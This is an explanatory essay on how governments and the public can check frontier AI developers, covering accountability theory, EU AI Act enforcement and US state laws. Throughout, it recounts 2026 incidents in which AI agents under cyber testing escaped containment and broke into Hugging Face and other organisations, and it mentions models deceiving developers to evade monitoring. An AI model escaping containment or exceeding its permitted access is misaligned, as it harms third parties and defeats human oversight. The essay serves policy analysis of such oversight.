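# Checking the power of dominant AI developers: regulation, negotiation and government accountability

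## The power of leading AI developers and what a check on it requires

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The five leading developers in late 2026 were OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. All five are American, and no government owns any of them. Governments have two main ways to restrain such companies. They can make and enforce binding rules, or they can negotiate with a company to accept limits that no law imposes on it. A government can also neglect these powers or use them against a company for bad reasons, so a check on developers also requires a way to hold the government accountable.

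A check here is one body's power to find out what another is doing and to stop, correct or penalise it.

### What the developers hold

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They stress that the two can also strengthen each other, as when a state gives a company subsidies and access to chips, or a company supplies a state with surveillance systems and weapons. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count some AI systems as actors in society in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. That view is harder to use when the question is restraint, because a court can fine a company and an official can question its staff, but neither can do the same to a model. It therefore seems better to begin with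 what the companies have.

One source of a leading AI developer's power is technical capability. It can build systems that very few others can, and it gets to use them first. The most serious incident of 2026 involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Those agents ran mainly on IM1, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not released, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

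Capital is another source of power. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion including share options and the like, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Investors got little control for their money. The company's seven co-founders, by majority vote, direct a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, according to the bdnews24 article *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic argues that it needs to concentrate control to reduce AI's risks. An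 independent body elects most of its board, but ordinary shareholders are a weak check on the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI computing power at 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half, though Epoch thinks their share may grow a good deal within a few years. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share alone at roughly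 a quarter. Google also develops frontier AI itself, rents computing power to its rivals and is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. A government that wants leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle go to the companies that rent them their hardware.

The developers also know things that outsiders do not. Singh and Reuel note that OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, and they argue that such secrecy hinders any body that might want to hold the company to account. By 2026 the more pressing gap was in what outsiders knew about conduct inside the company before there was a product to inspect.

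Governments depend on the developers too, for military and administrative tools and for economic growth. As evidence on growth, Singh and Reuel cite Singapore, where technology made up 17.7 per cent of GDP in 2024, but that figure covers the whole technology industry, not just AI. A government that depends on these companies may hesitate to act against one that could move elsewhere. The developers also have political influence through lobbying and helping to draft international rules.

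### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' skill at attacking computer systems when the agents under test escaped their closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers keep open-source AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK, they ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full control of one. The break-in exposed a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. OpenAI said the break-in had not affected customer data or the availability of services.

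Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its side on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion, and disclosed its part on 21 July. For five days, the public knew of the break-in but had not heard from the company whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement had a heading about the two firms partnering to address a security incident (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic also revealed that its own models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reported on 31 July in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that these models, too, had reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests. Within a week, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further unauthorised actions during security evaluations, by agents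 running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and OpenAI called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its makers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company had also missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the same report. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that day at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical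 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs had appeared in the weeks outside that window. OpenAI deserves some credit because the public learned of the missed warnings from its own report, but it also decided what the outside reviewers would examine.

In the TechRadar article, a manager at the security firm Forescout takes a mild view of the break-ins because the companies found these weaknesses in their own tests, before criminals could exploit the same routes at scale. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but it is less comforting for Hugging Face, which had likely never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* observed. The known damage was modest, but who bore it seems more important. A customer who dislikes a developer's conduct can stop paying, and a shareholder can sell. The organisations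 that the agents broke into had no such influence over the tests, because they had no part in the decision to run them and no way of knowing about them beforehand. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality, and it is one of the standard reasons for a government to step in.

According to an old argument in political philosophy, it would not be enough for the developers to learn from the summer and behave well from now on. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, takes the argument from the philosopher Philip Pettit and applies it to social media and advertising algorithms. On this view, one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. In the usual example, a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere tomorrow and the slave has to live with that in mind. A well-behaved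 developer that answers to nobody would be in the kind master's position.

Some philosophers, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, do not accept this. They hold that freedom depends on actual or likely interference, so for them the case for a check depends on how probable and how large the harm is. The summer's events give some reason to raise one's estimate of that harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet, though he is an interested party. Pettit's argument has the advantage of not needing a forecast. It also applies to governments, since officials who could shut a company down at will and with impunity would dominate it.

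### Accountability and its two links

People often use the word "accountability" to mean little more than good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines it more narrowly, so that researchers can check whether it exists in a given case. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

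Bovens's definition of accountability requires a particular forum to examine the actor's account, so publishing information is not enough. The actor must also feel obliged to give the account, which excludes one it could just as well have kept to itself. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them but requires only that they be possible, so the forum need not punish anyone. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce anything but can expose a failure to a parliament that can.

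Bovens had public bodies in mind, mainly those of the European Union, but the definition carries over to companies well enough. OpenAI's August report did explain the company's conduct, and the press did pass judgement on it. But the company chose the reviewers and set their period, and neither METR nor Redwood could impose a penalty. On Bovens's terms that is partial at best. (Accountability is also mostly retrospective. A check can include a power to stop something in advance, which Bovens would call control.)

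In a democracy these relationships form a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and accountability runs in the opposite direction. Those in the middle are both forum and actor, as when a minister questions officials and has to answer to parliament. For AI one can shorten the chain to two links, with the public holding the government to account and the government holding the developer to account.

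The second link differs from those in Bovens's chain, where, for example, ministers delegate power to officials. Nobody delegated power to OpenAI, which gained it by raising money and training models. Bovens allows for this, since a court can hold someone to account without having delegated anything to them. Without delegation, though, the government usually has to create a developer's duty to answer, by law or by agreement, before it can call on the developer to answer.

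Either link can fail while the other works. Suppose a law requires developers to report any incident like July's to an agency within three days. If the agency has no engineers who can read the logs and no power to fine, a developer can send in a vague page and carry on, even if voters care a great deal and ministers want to act. If the agency has both, it may get a full report, but the minister can bury it because her department relies on the company's software. Since the report is secret, no voter would find out.

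Elections are an imprecise tool for the first link, even when they work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that fears of closer scrutiny of AI rose after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Those fears were particularly about data centre construction, which has little to do with how agents behave in tests.

### From rules to bargains

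Regulation, in the strict sense, means binding rules made under public law that a public body can enforce. A voluntary agreement is at the other end of the range. The company agrees with a government to accept limits but faces no legal penalty for breaking them. Bovens similarly distinguishes actors who give an account because someone can force them to from those who do so freely. He places accountability "in the shadow of hierarchy" between the two, as with an ombudsman who cannot compel but reports to a parliament that can. Much bargaining with companies also falls in this middle region. A company may sign an agreement because it expects a law if it refuses, or a law may set a duty and let companies help write the details. An arrangement's place on this range does not settle how well it works, since a statute that nobody enforces may restrain a company less than a promise it is afraid to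 break.

Five questions help in comparing arrangements of such different kinds. Four of them follow Bovens's own standards fairly closely.

1. Can the checking body see what is happening? Bovens asks whether a forum has enough power of inquiry to uncover wrongdoing. In the Hugging Face case the outside reviewers had one week's events to examine, and the developer picked the week.
2. Can it compel? It may need to order a halt or a correction as well as a fine, and the penalty has to be large enough to matter to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.
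3. Does it last? Bovens has no exact counterpart, though he does ask whether accountability makes officials learn and improve. Developers bring out new models within months and can rewrite their own promises, and elections replace the officials who negotiated them.
4. Does the public have a say? For Bovens this means that elected bodies can monitor those who hold power and get them to change course. With AI it also has to take in people like those at Hugging Face, who bear the harm without being anyone's customer.
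5. Can its abuse be stopped? Officials can use a check to punish a critic or favour a friend, and a company can capture the agency that is supposed to watch it. The classic remedy is a further body, such as a court or an audit office, with power over the first.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and, sometimes for that reason, badly on another. Bovens gives the example of judicial review, the power of courts to examine whether a public body has acted within the law. It guards against abuse, but it also lets unelected judges overrule decisions made by voters' representatives. He also warns that very strict control can turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy, which would be a particular handicap for an agency that has to keep up with AI.

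## Binding rules: how the EU AI Act is enforced

The European Union's AI Act is probably the fullest attempt so far to put frontier developers under binding rules. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The most relevant chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. It applies to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, including developers based outside Europe. The duties in this chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained that power. The Commission uses it through a department called the AI Office.

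The year without enforcement left the Commission dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation. By May 2026 it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, and still could not say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked.

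### Which models, and which duties

The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes with the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

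Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. This duty can therefore begin before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument.

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. They must write technical documentation for each model, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. They must also give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

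For models with systemic risk, Article 55, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its hardware adequately against attack.

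The risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), so the summer's break-ins are close to what the drafters intended the rules to cover. Words like "adequate" leave a lot open to interpretation, and much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

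### From a question to a market ban

The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91. It may demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a developer to draw up, and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

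Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers fall short, or to investigate a systemic risk. The article mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how much further access can go. Evaluators may get the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and access to the infrastructure it runs on. They may get every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the developer to find out what the tests are.

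The Commission can appoint outside experts for an Article 92 evaluation, and it decides what they examine. It must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer may object to an expert who lacks independence. By contrast, OpenAI picked its own reviewers after the Hugging Face break-in.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply with a request can face a fine.

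Oddly, the list of duties that the Commission can ask a developer to comply with omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To demand better safeguards, the Commission seems to need an evaluation that supports the demand. Without one, it would have to go straight to restricting the model or fining the developer for the breach.

The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has probably broken the law. Articles 91 to 93 do not provide this power, so a company that received such an order might well contest it in court.

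Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses evaluators access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its side. The implementing regulation allows at least 21 days for a written reply of at most 50 pages. The Act's main protection against misuse of the Commission's power to fine is review by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

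### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 to request information within a month, almost certainly on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, gives that date for the first requests. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

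A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. According to Mondaq, the 30 or so companies had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Developers of some of the most advanced models received separate questions about safety and security.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact with the Commission by then. Officials said on 31 July that both had told it about their incidents before the public knew, according to Euronext. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,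 did not name the recipients when she spoke about the first requests in October, but she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies had arrived on 24 November. The Commission had asked how many incidents there were, which of them affected European companies, and how the two developers had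 since changed their risk assessments. As of early December, it had not fined anyone.

Almost five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in. That was slow, but the Commission now had written answers to questions the companies had not chosen, and it could fine the companies if they misled it. The public has not seen the answers. The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential material, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the Commission asked good questions or accepted poor replies.

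The AI Office has few people to do all this. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, fears that the hacking incidents will take up their time. She told Euronews for *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society.

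### Does the Act reach a model under test?

The Commission can fine OpenAI over the events of July only if it shows that the Act covered what the company was doing. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 2(8) also excludes such research from the Act's scope. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Lawyers who read the exemption literally conclude that the Act did not apply to a model like IM1, the unreleased prototype that most of the Hugging Face agents ran on.

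A Commission official answered them, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

This answer is awkward in two ways. The definition depends on whether a developer has placed the model on the market, and an escape is not obviously a release. The answer also makes the Act apply only after containment has failed, though a risk assessment is meant to prevent that failure. A developer that expects a fine after an escape does have a reason to strengthen its containment, but on this reading the AI Office could not inspect that containment beforehand.

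The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The two-week notification rule also supports this reading, since it can apply to a model still in training. The lawyers can answer that Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and that an unreleased prototype is by definition not a general-purpose AI model. "Development" would then cover only models that later go on sale.

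Another possible route is a model's use inside the company. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a developer normally places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's 2024 explanation. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. OpenAI could reply that a security test does not put anything into service.

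Not all of the summer's incidents depend on this point, since some involved Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption covers research only "before" a model reaches the market, so it is a much weaker defence for any model that was already available in the EU at the time. The Commission would have a better chance of winning its first case if it started with such a model. IM1 is the harder case and perhaps the more important one, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. The Court of Justice would ultimately have to decide.

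### How large a fine has to be

The point of a fine is mostly to influence companies that never pay one. In the simplest economic model, a company compares what it gains by breaking a rule with what it expects to lose. If *F* is the fine, *p* the probability that the authority catches and fines the company, and *g* the gain, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *g*

In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, so it is used here only as an illustration. A fine of 3 per cent would be $2.1 billion. If *p*, the probability of a fine, is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $210 million, or a little over a day's revenue, and the rule deters only breaches worth less than that to the company. To deter a breach worth $500 million, *p* would have to be above 24 per cent.

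A company that holds back a new model for a month keeps selling the old one, so it loses only the extra profit the new model would have made. But being first may be worth a lot. Virkkunen said in October that some developers were under competitive pressure and might release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch.

The probability of a fine could be as low as 10 per cent despite the Commission's wide powers, because the Commission has to learn of the breach, prove it and then defend the fine in court. If its chances of success at these steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the overall probability is 10 per cent. The real *p* will vary a lot with the kind of breach. Hugging Face noticed the intruders on its own servers, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. But if a developer skimps on a risk assessment and no harm follows, there is no victim to complain.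 The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, which may help it learn of such breaches.

The fine could also be much smaller than the example suggests, because three per cent is a maximum and the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate. The maximum depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, so it can change a lot for companies that grow this fast. Four quarters like Anthropic's $1.4 billion quarter in 2025 would cap a fine at about $168 million, while four like its $17 billion quarter in 2026 would cap it at about $2 billion. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, as the wording suggests, a slower investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum fine.

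Losing the EU market could cost far more. If, for illustration, a fifth of that $70 billion came from the EU, a six-month withdrawal would cost the company $7 billion in sales, over three times the maximum fine. But the Commission does not want Europeans to go without the best models. Virkkunen said in July 2026 that models with high cyber capabilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Developers can see that a ban would hurt their European customers, so the threat may be less frightening than its size suggests. The threat would be most believable for a model that few Europeans use yet.

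### Objections to the Act

Cost is the most common complaint about rules of this kind, and the European Commission has accepted part of it. According to its service site for the Act, the Commission's 2025 consultations found problems in putting the Act into practice, and it proposed amendments in response. Supporters answer that companies also benefit. Amy Worley of Berkeley Research Group, a consultancy, told Axios, in *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), that the Act at least gives companies a standard, and that watermarking AI-generated content can help them defend against lawsuits. Cost is a stronger objection for small firms than for frontier developers. The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and a company of Anthropic's size can afford to test and document its models.

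The complaint about delay is better supported. The 2026 amendments moved the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but that was two years after the Act entered into force. The extra capacity to evaluate models that Virkkunen announced in July is not due until 2027. Interim measures could speed up enforcement in an emergency if they survive a court challenge.

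Some critics doubt that a statute can keep up with AI. Trevor Fitzpatrick, quoted in the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026), points out that the Act assumes a system can be well defined when it is deployed and that its risks then stay stable. AI agents fit neither assumption well. He also sees an "evaluation gap", because companies deploy AI faster than regulators or the industry can measure what it does. The usual reply, made in Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, is that the Act classifies general-purpose models by capability and potential impact rather than by a fixed list of technologies. The Commission can also amend the 10²⁵ threshold without passing a new law. These are good replies about which models the Act covers, but they help less with the evaluation gap, which the EU can close only by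 hiring people and building tests.

The remaining objection comes from Washington. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen the dispute, which began before the Act was enforced. SunStar's *EU probes Meta over AI access to WhatsApp* (2025) reports that the United States had already repeatedly criticised EU regulators for singling out American firms when the Commission opened a competition case against Meta in December 2025.

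Any rule for the most capable models will fall mainly on American companies for now. The August requests also went to firms in Europe and Asia, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. A developer that thinks a fine is unfair can challenge it at the Court of Justice. European civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

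Trade pressure can weaken the Act even if its text stays the same. If the Commission holds back from a case because it fears tariffs, *p* falls for every developer that hears about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the possible delay to January is because officials need more time with the companies' replies or because they are worried about the US government's reaction.

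## US state laws, outside audits and the dispute over federal pre-emption

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, and the binding rules written for frontier developers come from three states. The first, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

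### What the three laws require

California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025), New York's *S. 8828* (New York State Senate) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share most of their wording. All three apply to a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The five leading developers are all far above that. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents too, but each law's main penalty clause applies only to large ones.

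A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

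| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
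| Who can sue for the main penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |

Under these laws, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which is perhaps their most useful feature. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law turns existing promises into duties. But the developer still writes the framework, and it can drop an inconvenient promise by publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change.

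New York's law gives officials more room to adapt, because the new office can write further rules, including on what a developer must disclose after an incident. The developers pay the office's running costs and must file a statement with it before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company of this size. None of the three laws lets officials order a dangerous model off the market, as the European Commission can.

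### The Hugging Face break-in under state law

Unreleased models are less of a problem for state laws than for EU law. The state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone sells it. If IM1 was above the threshold, OpenAI's framework had to cover the risks of using it internally, including the risk that the model would evade the company's oversight.

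The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" covers access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but the known damage at Hugging Face was far below the definition's $1 billion threshold. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour doesn't count. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so that exclusion might not apply, but the state would still have to prove deception and the increase in risk. The only one of the three laws then in force may therefore not have required a report of the most serious AI incident of 2026.

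California's legislators narrowed SB 53's incident-reporting duty before passing the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one change limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The change is defensible, because an agency that receives a report about every odd test result may miss the important ones. But it also leaves out near misses in those categories, which a safety agency would want to know about.

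### What a million dollars deters

California caps the fine, *F* in the deterrence formula *p* × *F* > *g*, at $1 million. Even if the probability of a fine, *p*, were 100 per cent, the law would deter only breaches whose gain, *g*, was less than $1 million. If *p* were 10 per cent, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes, based on an unconfirmed estimate of $70 billion in annual revenue.

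The higher maximum penalty for later violations in New York and Illinois makes little difference. To outweigh a breach worth $500 million to a developer, either state would have to win the maximum penalty for 168 separate violations. For a single violation, the EU could fine a company with the same revenue up to $2.1 billion.

The Assembly committee's analysis records that an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million. New York lowered its fines too, and dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

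A lawsuit can hurt a company by more than the penalty. If an attorney general accused a newly listed company like Anthropic of misleading the public about catastrophic risk, investors and customers would notice. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, which gives the public some influence over whether anyone sues. The organisations that suffer the harm have less influence, because the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue over a violation, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. Hugging Face would have to persuade an attorney general to act or find a claim under some other law.

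These laws work mainly by producing information, so their value depends a good deal on whether that information is true. Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires an outsider to check it.

### How an external audit works

An external audit is an assessment of a company's controls by an outside body, and its scope matters most. From 2028, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the part of Illinois's SB 315 that contains the framework and publication duties. This is different from testing whether a model is dangerous. For example, if a developer's framework promises a containment test before staff use a new model widely, and the developer skips the test for one model, the auditor can ask for the records and report the omission. If the framework never promised the test, the auditor has much less to object to.

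The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Unlike the EU's rules for evaluators, SB 315 does not expressly mention access to the model itself.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed these for company accounts over decades, but there is much less agreement on how to audit a safety framework. The law requires auditors to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied", and two competent auditors could examine the same records and disagree.

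The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and material bearing on its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. Even officials who ask the developer for the report may get only a redacted version.

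The remedy under SB 315 is weak because the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations and the auditor cannot block a model's release. But a bad report could give the Attorney General the evidence to sue a developer for breaking its own framework. Like Bovens's ombudsman, the auditor has to rely on someone else to act. Because the first penalty is capped at $1 million, developers may fear bad publicity most.

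### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor who has "demonstrated competence", but it has no register of people who meet that test. California took the opposite approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither SB 53 nor the voluntary scheme in SB 813 requires a frontier developer to be audited.

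California's SB 813, which became chapter 179 of the year's statutes according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January under the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency is to set requirements for the organisations' expertise and methods. In a fuller description of the bill, the office added that the organisations must be independent of the companies they assess and that working groups would help to identify safety standards. If those standards are good, auditors in Illinois could use them too.

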